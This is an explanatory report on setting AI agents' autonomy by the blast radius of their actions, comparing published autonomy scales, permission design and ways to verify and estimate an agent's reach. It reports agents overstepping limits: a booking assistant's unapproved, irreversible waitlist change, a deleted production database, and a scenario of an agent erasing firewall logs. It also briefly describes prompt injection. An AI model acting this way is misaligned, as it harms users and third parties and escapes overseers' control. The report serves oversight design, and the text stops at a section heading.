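# Matching AI agent autonomy to the blast radius of its actions

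## Agents, permissions and blast radius

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, calling a service or sending a payment. Whoever deploys one has to decide which actions it may take alone, which it must ask about first, and which it should be unable to take. One proposal is to decide this by blast radius, the engineers' term for everything a wrong or hijacked action could damage before someone stops it. The agent would act alone where a mistake could do little damage, wait for a person's permission where a mistake could do a lot, and have no access at all where requiring permission would not be enough protection.

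In a minor case from August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved that step and the assistant could not reverse it. The harm was limited to one customer's place on the list, but an agent with access to a company's servers can go wrong in much the same way and do far more damage.

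### Tool calls

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding ordinary software that gives it a task and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop continues until the task is done or something interrupts it.

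Each of these requests is a tool call: one request by an agent to a piece of software that reads or changes something. Looking up a customer's address is a tool call, and so is deleting the customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's models, takes the tool call as its unit of analysis for a practical reason. Anthropic often cannot see how its customers have assembled their agents, but it can see the individual calls. The price is that each action appears in isolation, and a run of innocent calls can add up to a harmful one. (Reading a customer list may be fine and sending an email may be fine; emailing the list to an outsider is a data breach.)

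The model never accesses the database directly. Other software carries out its requests, and an organisation can add a check before they take effect.

### Where the power to act comes from

A tool call takes effect only if the receiving system accepts it. That system usually decides by checking a credential, a secret key or token that shows who is making the call. Decades ago, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that holds authorisations a "principal" and one particular form of access a "permission". Permission to read a file, for example, is separate from permission to write to it.

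Some organisations give an agent its own credentials. Others let it use its user's credentials, which is quicker to set up but usually grants far more access than the task needs, because the agent can then do whatever the user can do. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes a colleague with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it, giving everyone who uses the agent access to the records too. An attacker who takes over the agent gains all of its creator's access.

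In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security bodies from five countries say each agent should have a distinct identity with its own keys. They also say the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of their invented scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs security patches broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply the patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even though that isn't part of its job.

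Telling the agent in its instructions to leave the logs alone might have helped some of the time. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that such a warning changes what the model reads without changing what it can do. Those abilities can be hard to list. An agent with no permission to delete a backup may still be able to fetch a stored administrator's token, edit the policy that controls who may delete backups, or ask a less restricted service to delete the backup. An inventory limited to the tools named in the agent's instructions will miss all of these routes.

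The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Computer scientists were recommending it by the mid-1970s because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Jarmak adds a time limit: the agent should hold a permission only for as long as the task requires it. The rule causes problems when organisations apply it crudely. Jarmak cites an account of a year of agents inside a single organisation, where agents with too narrow a view made decisions from partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. The suggested solution is to treat reading and writing separately, so that an agent can inspect nearly everything relevant but change very little of it. Sensitive data needs limits on reading as well, since an agent can disclose whatever it can read. Engineers enforce such limits with tokens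 that carry narrow permissions, called scopes.

### Autonomy and agency

An agent's autonomy is how far its designers let it act without a person's involvement. Its agency is what it can do with its tools and permissions, whether or not anyone must approve. People often call an agent "autonomous" when they mean that it is powerful.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency and gives two examples. The first agent has only a calculator and runs in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums with nobody watching. Its autonomy is high and its agency is very low. The second has many tools, such as a web browser, an email account and the user's files, but asks the user before using any of them. Its agency is high because it could do a great deal, but its autonomy is low because it does nothing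 without the user's approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agency rather philosophically, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, narrow it to what a system can perceive and affect, which an engineer can check. Their examples are also closer to real deployments. One agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but cannot alter official records. Another can update a database record or send a formal notice, but only when a human operator triggers that step.

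Developers can change an agent's autonomy without changing its agency, and vice versa. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. A user who switches on automatic approval raises its autonomy without giving it any new tool or permission. Removing an agent's access to email lowers its agency, however closely anyone supervises it. Safin and Balta argue that the two are coupled in practice, because an agent working with less supervision has fewer of its errors corrected. Their argument is about which combinations are wise, and developers can still set each property separately. Both works also divide autonomy into five numbered levels, one of several competing scales.

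Under these definitions, requiring approval lowers an agent's autonomy but does not change its agency. If a person approves one small database change and the agent makes it with a credential that also allows erasing the database, the agent can still erase the database. Jarmak also makes the point that approval does not fix overbroad credentials.

### Blast radius

A blast radius is the distance within which an explosion does damage. Engineers who run large computing services borrowed the phrase to describe how far the effects of a failure spread. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has designed its services to limit that spread since at least 2008, when it introduced "Availability Zones", groups of data centres that share no power supply or core network with one another. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, explained in *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization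 at AWS* (2018) that a power failure in one zone leaves the others running. Engineers also often release new software one zone at a time, which helps to confine a bad release. AWS later divided some services further into cells, each handling a separate set of customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares these cells to the watertight compartments of a ship.

In *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services* (2016), Vogels called managing the "blast radius" of a failure a "fundamental skill", because everything fails eventually and the rest of the system has to keep working when it does.

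The phrase moved easily from accidents to attacks, since a stolen password, like a faulty power unit, can bring down other systems. David Rosenthal's blog post *Blast Radius* (2021), which defines the term as the extent of an incident's impact, illustrates both with login systems. When Microsoft's login system failed for about five hours in September 2020, customers who had not already logged in could lose access to Outlook and Teams. In 2013, intruders compromised the server that controlled logins at Stanford University. The university concluded that it could trust nothing on its network and secretly built a complete replacement. Security guidance now uses the term routinely. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that a breach will happen and to minimise its blast radius, and presents least privilege as a way to do that.

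"Blast radius" has a looser meaning when applied to agents. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in agent interactions, treats it essentially as the set of resources a subject can reach, directly or through a chain of dependencies. Jarmak defines it as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. A definition that can guide decisions about autonomy needs three components.

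- **Reach** is the systems, data, money and people an agent can affect, directly or through other systems.
- **Severity** is how bad the damage would be to whatever the action reaches.
- **Time** is how long the action and its effects continue before something stops them.

Reach alone can be a misleading measure of how much harm an agent can do. An agent that can restart any of a thousand test servers can do little harm, while one that can edit only the bank account number of a large supplier can send a month's payments to a thief.

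An incident that Jarmak relates involves all three components. In spring 2026 a practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. That is too fast for a person to notice and intervene. The credentials that opened the database also opened the backup store, and the company could not recover the backups. The story is self-reported and isn't evidence of how often such incidents happen. But it does show why a diagram of separate boxes is poor evidence of what an agent can reach, since the same credentials can open systems that are drawn separately.

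Time matters for slower failures as well. *Airlock* (2026) tested how faults spread among cooperating agents, including in a simulated smart home. There, a planning agent writes a bad entry into a shared schedule, an assistant reads it into memory, and the lamps start receiving wrong commands. In tests on seven other workflows where the alert came late, the fault had typically contaminated five tasks by the time the alert fired, or 48% of all it would eventually reach, so about half the spread was still preventable. However, blocking all device commands in the smart home also blocked commands from a separate automation agent that had never read the schedule.

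An action can be stopped because the agent lacks the permission it needs, or because a person or monitoring program notices and halts it. Permission limits work even when nobody is watching, which is one reason engineers tend to prefer them.

Blast radius doesn't depend on how likely an agent is to make a mistake. A careful agent and a careless one with the same credentials and monitoring have the same blast radius, although the careless one will cause more accidents. This makes the measure useful for judging how much damage a hijacked agent could do. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent's good record on ordinary work is then weak reassurance, but the limits on what it can reach still apply.

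### A coding agent with two environments

Coding agents illustrate these ideas well because so much agent activity is coding. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from late 2025 and early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications was common enough to form its own category. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where developers keep and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

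Suppose a company runs a web shop and uses a coding agent to fix bugs. A customer complains that the checkout page adds the delivery charge twice. Working alone, the agent reads the complaint, finds the faulty code, corrects it in a separate copy, runs the automated tests and deploys the corrected version to the test environment, a replica of the shop with made-up customers and no real money.

Releases to production, the live shop, need an engineer's approval. The agent prepares the release and describes the change, then waits while an engineer reads it and either approves it or sends it back. The deployment system accepts only the version the engineer approved. Engineers call this waiting point an approval gate.

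The agent is equally skilled in the test environment and in production, and the corrected code is the same, but a bad fix could do more damage in production. In the test environment, it breaks a replica, and a few employees lose an afternoon. In production, it could overcharge every customer who checks out, or block checkout entirely, until someone notices and restores the old version.

Some products already make a similar trade. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites the fully automatic mode in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The paper explains this mode by the fact that the agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer that limits the damage it can do. However, a tighter sandbox also limits what the agent can accomplish.

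All of this depends on the test environment being actually separate from production. Suppose someone at the web shop copied the production database password into a settings file on the test server months ago to track down a fault, and forgot to remove it. The agent can deploy to the test environment without approval, and every deployment it makes there can now reach the live customer records.

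## Autonomy levels and where the scales disagree

The web shop's coding agent works alone in the test environment but waits for an engineer before it releases anything to customers. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published numbered autonomy scales, and this agent ranks one step below the top on one scale and in the middle of another. A company policy of "no agents above Level 3" therefore doesn't settle whether the company may run this agent. The scales differ partly in their numbering and partly in their definition of autonomy.

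### The standards that agent scales borrow from

Numbered scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Agent designers now tend to copy a scale from the car industry.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2 it does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving. A Level 3 system can hand the driving back, so the definition quoted in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels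 of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) requires a "fallback-ready user" who will respond when the system requests it. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, but the system still works only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain. Level 5 removes that restriction.

*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that a level applies to one driving automation system within a car, not to the whole car as people often assume. A single car could therefore have a Level 2 system for motorways and a Level 4 system for parking.

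The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) has a similar scale for AI systems in general. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists its levels as no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system with high automation performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and one with full automation performs the entire mission that way. The supervisor can be a simple rule-based program instead of a person, which matters for agents because software often checks their actions before any human does.

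The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach in 2005 with ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025; not Anthropic's similarly titled study) quotes NIST's definition of a fully autonomous system as one expected to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". It also quotes NIST's statement that the levels depend on factors including "mission complexity and environmental difficulty". Under ALFUS, then, two robots with equally little supervision can have different levels because one has the harder job.

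All of these standards predate today's agents. In September 2026, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed ways of evaluating agents and compared three autonomy scales, all from researchers rather than a standards body. Three scales are too few to rule out an agent scale from NIST, ISO/IEC or ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. But people who needed a scale that year were still borrowing existing ones. The TrustX framework took its levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang in July, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapted J3016 in October.

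### Five roles for the user

The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has one level for each role a user can play. To show that the levels are a design choice, the essay keeps the agent fixed and changes only how the agent interacts with the user. In its example, the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

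At Level 1 the user is an **operator**, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. It can propose actions but carries them out only after the user approves.

At Level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. The essay puts Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, at this level, which is a little confusing because "operator" is its name for the user's role at Level 1.

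At Level 3, the user becomes a **consultant**. The agent leads and consults the user, for instance on which part of the literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take control or edit the agent's output directly.

At Level 4 the user is an **approver**, and the agent contacts them only when it can't proceed alone, such as when it lacks a password, hits a failure that stops the work or needs sign-off for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions require approval. Before writing up its findings, the Level 4 agent proposes a short bullet-pointed document and waits for a yes or no, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

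At Level 5, the user is an **observer**. The agent takes the user's request and returns a finished report. While it works, the user can read its activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't give it any other input.

### Six levels of permission

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) proposed a scale for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that Reavis co-founded and runs. Reavis deliberately copied the six-level structure of J3016. The proposal is one person's draft and invites readers to argue that it isn't worth developing, so it has less authority than the Alliance's name might suggest. It is still useful here because it is organised around permission.

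- Level 0: the AI provides information and people perform every action.
- Level 1: the AI can act, but a person approves each action first.
- Level 2: a person approves a plan or a batch, such as a reorganisation of some code, and the AI makes the dozens of changes it involves.
- Level 3: the AI decides and acts alone within set boundaries, and stops to ask when it reaches one.
- Level 4: the AI works alone across a broad area, while people watch for anything unusual and step in if necessary.
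- Level 5: the AI can set its own goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour, with only strategic oversight.

Up to Level 3, a person approves more at each level, going from a single action to a plan to a range of possible actions. Reavis suggests several ways to limit that range. An agent might be free to change configuration files but not delete them, to work on development systems but not production, or to approve expenses up to $1,000. At Level 4, people mostly stop giving permission and rely on their ability to notice problems. Reavis therefore wants a senior executive to accept the risk of a Level 4 system and suggests that it might need weekly review, compared with perhaps once a year at Level 1.

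Reavis also insists that software must enforce the boundaries, and calls a boundary that exists only in a written policy "meaningless".

### Three more scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is mainly about how capable AI systems are, but it includes an early autonomy scale for language-model systems. The scale has six levels. Level 0 involves no AI, and from Level 1 to Level 5 the AI is, in order, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an "agent". Feng, McDonald and Zhang reused "consultant" and "collaborator" for the user's role and put them in the opposite order, so "consultant" means an AI at Level 2 on the DeepMind scale and a person at Level 3 on theirs.

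AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from November 2025, sorts agents into four "scopes" and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 it can look at calendars and suggest a time but can't book anything. In Scope 2 it sends the invitation after the user approves. In Scope 3 the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without checking back. In Scope 4 the agent acts without a request: it reads an automatic summary of a video call, finds that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and books it.

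AWS also distinguishes agency from autonomy, but its scopes raise both together, from none to limited to high to full. As a result, some agents don't clearly fit any one scope. The calculator agent described earlier can't change anything outside its own sums, so it looks like Scope 1. But it runs continuously without anyone starting each task, which is a feature of Scope 4.

The newest scale differs in purpose, as it is part of a proposal for rules on who may obtain which AI systems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would have regulators consider four factors, including autonomy, which it rates from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only responds to prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn after a person confirms. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with delegated authority over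 external actions. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify its own deployment.

The last step oddly puts creating sub-agents, which is routine, alongside an agent acquiring resources for itself, which is alarming. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, already had a feature in November 2023 that could create sub-agents without a fixed limit.

### One agent on eight scales

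None of these works rates the web shop's agent, so the levels given for it below are inferred from their definitions. The car standard applies only by analogy.

| Scale | Range | The web shop's agent | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 1 to 5 | 4 | The engineer's role is to sign off on the consequential step |
| Reavis, Cloud Security Alliance | 0 to 5 | 3 | The agent is free inside a boundary and must ask at its edge |
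| *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* | 0 to 5 | 4, loosely | The AI drives the work and a person gives feedback |
| AWS | 1 to 4 | 3 for test work, 2 for releases | Only releases need approval |
| Toh and Jain | 0 to 4 | 2 | A plan of several steps has a human checkpoint |
| SAE J3016, by analogy | 0 to 5 | 4 | The system does the whole task within a limited domain |
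| ISO/IEC 22989 | None to full | High automation | Part of the mission needs no intervention |
| NIST's ALFUS | Varies with difficulty | Not fully autonomous | The mission includes a release that needs a person |

The one-level gap between 4 on the Feng scale and 3 on the Alliance scale matters because the 4 is the highest level that most companies would consider, while the 3 is the middle of the range. Both descriptions fit the agent well, and Reavis even uses permission to work on development systems but not production as an example of a Level 3 boundary. The numbers differ because the scales divide autonomy differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use three levels for ways of sharing the work with a user, which leaves only one between close consultation and no input at all. Reavis uses three levels for the size of the permission and two for agents that people only watch or steer from a distance.

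By default, Claude Code plans the work itself and asks before each action, which is exactly Reavis's Level 1. It is hard to place among the five roles. Its user is an approver, which suggests Level 4, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also gives an agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy. The roles mostly track who leads the work, and an agent can lead while constantly asking permission.

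The DeepMind placement is approximate because DeepMind's descriptions suit conversation better than long tasks. If an engineer hands the agent each complaint, the agent could equally count as a Level 2 consultant, which takes on a substantive role but only when a person invokes it. AWS's scale also depends on who starts the task, so an agent that begins whenever a complaint arrives could count as Scope 4 even though it does the same work. AWS's own descriptions of Scope 3 differ slightly. The original matrix describes an agent that can ask for guidance but carry on without it, while AWS guidance for the public sector describes one that passes higher-risk situations to a person.

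Toh and Jain give the agent the lowest relative position because they set the level by the human checkpoint, however much the agent does between checkpoints. The car standard places the agent high because it has no equivalent of an approval gate. Its levels assign the driving to the person or the system, and none describes a system that drives by itself but needs permission for one turn. If the engineer had to do the release by hand when the agent reached production, Level 3 would be the closer match.

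The ISO/IEC and ALFUS results depend on where the mission ends. If the agent's job is to put a tested fix in the test environment, it completes the entire job without intervention, which is full automation under ISO/IEC. If the job is to fix the checkout for customers, the agent doesn't complete it without intervention. A manager could therefore raise the agent's level by redefining its job.

### What a level describes

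Lassiter and Bent sort their three scales by whether each is built around the tasks an agent performs, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. The last two differ when a person changes role during a task, though they can sound like the same relationship described from opposite ends. For example, the web shop's engineer has no part in the repair but then plays a decisive part in the release.

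A more practical choice is whether to assign one level to the whole agent or a separate level to each kind of action. By Reavis's definitions, the web shop's agent is at Level 3 as a whole, but its releases are at Level 1 because a person approves each one. A single level is convenient for an inventory of agents, but the engineer setting up the deployment system can't use it to decide which requests to hold. Reavis leaves open whether one system should have one level or several, and worries that several would make the framework unwieldy.

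Levels for individual actions seem clearly better for matching autonomy to blast radius. Blast radius differs between a test deployment and a live one, so a single level for the agent would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. J3016 is a reasonable precedent because it handles a similar problem in cars by attaching the level to a particular system rather than to the car. The drawback is that someone has to list the actions, and there is no ready-made list for an agent that can run arbitrary code.

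### Whether capability and consequence count

These works use "capability" in two senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses it to mean how well an agent performs, for example on benchmarks. Reavis uses it to mean what an agent is able to do, such as making payments or running code, which is close to agency. Neither includes capability in the autonomy level, but Reavis wants a second table that specifies the controls for each combination of level and capability.

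Other researchers take performance into account. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* takes an intermediate position, in which better models "unlock" higher levels of autonomy but designers may still choose a lower one. The AI researcher Mirsky goes further, with a scale from 0 to 5 on which an agent reaches Level 3 only if it can recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, and puts them at Level 2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

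This is a sensible way to describe progress but a dangerous way to set controls. An agent that acts without supervision and doesn't know its limits gets a lower number than one that does know them. Someone could take the low number to mean that the agent needs fewer safeguards, when it needs more. Numbers can also mislead because under the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, another scheme for governing agents, a higher number means more human sign-off. If the purpose is to decide who must approve what, competence should inform the choice of level, but the level itself should record only who approves what.

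The same reasoning applies to consequence, where the scales differ even more. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* defines its levels partly by consequence. A Level 3 system carries out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and a Level 4 system also carries out high-criticality acts within a bounded domain. A system that handles only trivial acts therefore can't rise above Level 3, however little people supervise it. Toh and Jain treat the consequence of a system's field, such as aviation or financial markets, as a separate axis from autonomy. They assign the system to the highest access tier that any of their four axes indicates.

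Keeping consequence separate lets people check whether an agent's autonomy suits its blast radius, which they can't do if the autonomy score already includes the blast radius. Reavis makes a similar point, that Level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions carries a very different risk from Level 3 autonomy over financial transactions.

Even the scales whose designers tried to exclude consequence depend on it in practice. A Level 4 agent on the Feng scale asks for sign-off on "consequential actions", and Scope 2 of the AWS matrix requires approval for "all actions of consequence". Someone has to decide which actions are consequential before anyone can tell whether an agent fits either description. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent may struggle to identify them reliably and lists this as an open question. The web shop's deployment system avoids the problem by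 holding every production release, so the agent never has to judge whether a release is important.

### The top level

The highest level means something different on almost every scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it as an agent that accepts no input except an off-switch, while Reavis defines it as one that sets its own goals. AWS's top scope covers agents that start their own tasks, and the top of Toh and Jain's axis covers agents that acquire resources or change their own deployment. In driving automation, a Level 5 car can drive anywhere, but its passenger still chooses the destination.

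These definitions describe different agents. Suppose an economist asks the Level 5 agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for a report. The agent accepts no further input, but it can't be at Reavis's Level 5 because the economist set the goal, and it falls under AWS's Scope 3 because a person started the task. AWS's meeting scheduler starts its own tasks and sits at the top of the AWS matrix, but it falls below Level 5 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* because its users could cancel a booking or correct it at any time. AWS also lists repeated self-improvement among the characteristics of Scope 4, so the scheduler is in the same category as a system that rewrites itself.

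The DeepMind definition conflicts most directly with the observer role. According to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Level 5 system can act in line with people's wishes without continuous oversight but "knows when to consult humans". On the Feng scale, an agent that consults anyone is below Level 5. The gym-booking assistant that took a stranger off a waiting list would fail the DeepMind definition because it showed poor judgement in acting without checking with its user.

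Some of the dispute over whether anyone should deploy a top-level agent comes from people meaning different things by the top level. Reavis rules out Level 5 for businesses today because the controls to operate it safely don't exist, while AWS offers security advice for Scope 4. But Reavis means agents that choose their own goals, and AWS's example is a scheduler that responds to meeting notes, so they could agree about both systems.

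*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* both define their levels by decreasing user input, but they disagree about the highest level. The first argues that risk increases with each level and objects even to building the highest. The second accepts that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases but allows two exceptions: tasks so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, and closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

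The exception for complex tasks is weak. It may justify stopping users from editing the agent's analysis, but it hardly justifies taking away their ability to refuse an action. A user who can't follow the statistics can still see that the agent is about to send the analysis to the wrong person. The exception for closed environments is stronger, because a closed environment limits the possible damage directly instead of relying on the agent's behaviour. But this only works if the environment is actually closed, as the copied password in the web shop's test environment illustrates.

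### How to verify a level

When a company says its agent is at Level 3, a customer or regulator may reasonably want evidence. Reavis lists how to audit an autonomy level as an unresolved question. Researchers have proposed reading the agent's code, testing how much help it needs, and having a third party certify the result.

Cihon and colleagues tried the first method on applications built with AutoGen, scoring five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: what actions the system can take, and how confined its environment is. Three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed path or have a limit, how often the system consults a person, and how easily people can see what it is doing. In this report's terms, the method measures agency and autonomy together.

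Much of the evidence consists of settings that an inspector can search for. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", where the agent seeks input after every step, "terminate", where it continues until someone tells it to stop, or "never", where it doesn't wait for anyone. Another setting determines whether code runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that keeps the code from directly altering the host machine. An inspector can check these settings without running the agent, so the method costs little and can't cause an accident. It might also work across thousands of projects.

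Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for lack of human consultation. Most applications kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults has a good deal of influence over how much autonomy agents have. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran its code outside the container.

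The scorers' agreement was decent overall, at 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was uneven, however:

| Attribute | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|
| Orchestration of agents | 0.67 |
| Human consultation | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The lowest figure is for actions, which limits the method's use for estimating blast radius. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers add their own tools and combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what a system can do. An environment that appears confined can also affect the outside through calls to other systems. Someone who reads only the code may see that an agent calls a database but not whether its credential allows it to erase the database.

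Agreement on the human consultation scores was good, but that doesn't make them meaningful. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in the same terms: one sub-agent involves a person, and the sub-agents that execute the work don't. Yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score on this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. That may reflect whether the person is the main source of input or only a fallback, but someone who saw only the scores would think the two systems were opposites. With the web shop's agent, an inspector who looked only at the agent's own code could conclude that it never consults anyone, because its approval gate is in the deployment system.

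*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* objects that code can't show how an agent and its user actually interact, and proposes an **assisted evaluation** instead. The evaluator picks a set of tasks and a pass mark, then runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a standby user begins to help in the manner of Level 4, by approving and rejecting actions, and the evaluator runs the tasks again. The help increases one level at a time until the agent passes. If $s(\ell)$ is the agent's score when the user plays the role for level $\ell$, and $T$ is the pass mark, the agent's level is

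$$L = \max\{\ell : s(\ell) \ge T\}.$$

The standby user can be another AI system, which would reduce the expense. Establishing that an agent is at Level 1 still takes five rounds. An evaluator can skip some rounds by starting at the level that seems most likely and moving up or down.

A more serious problem than cost is that the essay keeps capability out of the level, but $s(\ell)$ measures capability. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that fixes 85% of a set of bugs alone is at Level 5. If it is then given harder bugs and fixes 60% alone and 82% with a user approving its steps, it drops to Level 4, though its design hasn't changed. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would drop further still, even though it works with no supervision. The result for the web shop's agent would depend on how the tasks are worded. With nobody available to approve a release, it fails every task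 that ends in production and may pass every task that ends in the test environment.

An assisted evaluation therefore measures how much help an agent needs to do a job well, which is useful when choosing an autonomy level. To test whether an agent stays at the level its developer has chosen, an evaluator would do better to give it tasks that encourage it to exceed that level and see whether anything stops it.

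*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests issuing an **autonomy certificate**, a digital document stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. An outside certifier then runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if they support the argument. The certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

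It is difficult to establish that an agent will operate no higher than its certified level, since an agent that asked for approval a thousand times in testing may not always do so. A developer can make a stronger case by pointing to a gate that the agent cannot open. Users can also raise the level after certification by switching on automatic approval, which Anthropic has measured among Claude Code users. A lower level may not mean much less risk. The essay compares two agents that can earn money, one on its own and the other after a single click of approval, and concludes that their risks are similar.

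A certificate covers a specific set of tools and a specific environment, so the developer has to renew it when either changes. A new tool for editing a database would require a new submission, although the certifier could handle minor updates faster. The renewal rule is sound in principle, but it relies on someone noticing the change. The employee who copied the production password onto the web shop's test server changed what the agent could reach without modifying the agent itself, and would have had no reason to tell a certifier.

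## How blast radius is estimated

Nobody at the web shop meant the coding agent to reach live customer records, so no official list of its permissions would mention the password that someone copied onto the test server. An estimate of blast radius is only useful if it turns up things like that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) recommends starting from the worst that could happen if the system made a mistake or someone misused it. Working that out takes five steps:

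1. List every credential and tool the agent holds.
2. Work out what each one really permits.
3. Follow dependencies to the systems that would fail next.
4. Add what the agent could find, or what others could give it, while it works.
5. Put a loss on the worst plausible outcome.

### Listing what the agent holds

The agent's configuration names its tools, but credentials also sit in places that few people think of as part of the agent, such as files in its working folder or a logged-in user's browser session. For each tool or credential, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests asking what the system can read, write, execute or delegate. Delegation is easy to leave out, but an agent that can pass a task to a second agent can in effect use the second agent's permissions, even if nobody granted them to the first.

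The reason someone issued a credential is a poor guide to what it permits. For the web shop's agent, the list might look like this:

| What the agent holds | Why it has it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the code store | To correct the shop's code | Changing any file in that code, including the automated tests |
| Key for the test server | To try out fixes | Running any program on that server and reading every file there |
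| Complaints tool | To read bug reports | Reading the names, addresses and orders attached to them |
| Command line | To run the tests | Running any program and contacting any website |

The information for the third column has to come from the systems that accept the credentials, because the agent's code won't show it. An engineer can read those systems' access rules or try each credential to see what it gives access to.

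The list also goes out of date quickly. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing agents at financial institutions, gives several reasons. An agent chooses its tools while running, it may hand work to agents its owner never configured, and an outside company can update the underlying model without the institution changing anything. The paper proposes that software scan the agents' configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone edits one. An agent without a validated entry in the resulting inventory could not run.

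This would be a big improvement on a spreadsheet that someone updates once a year. But the scan records only the dependencies that developers have declared, so it misses any password they have forgotten about.

### Following the dependencies

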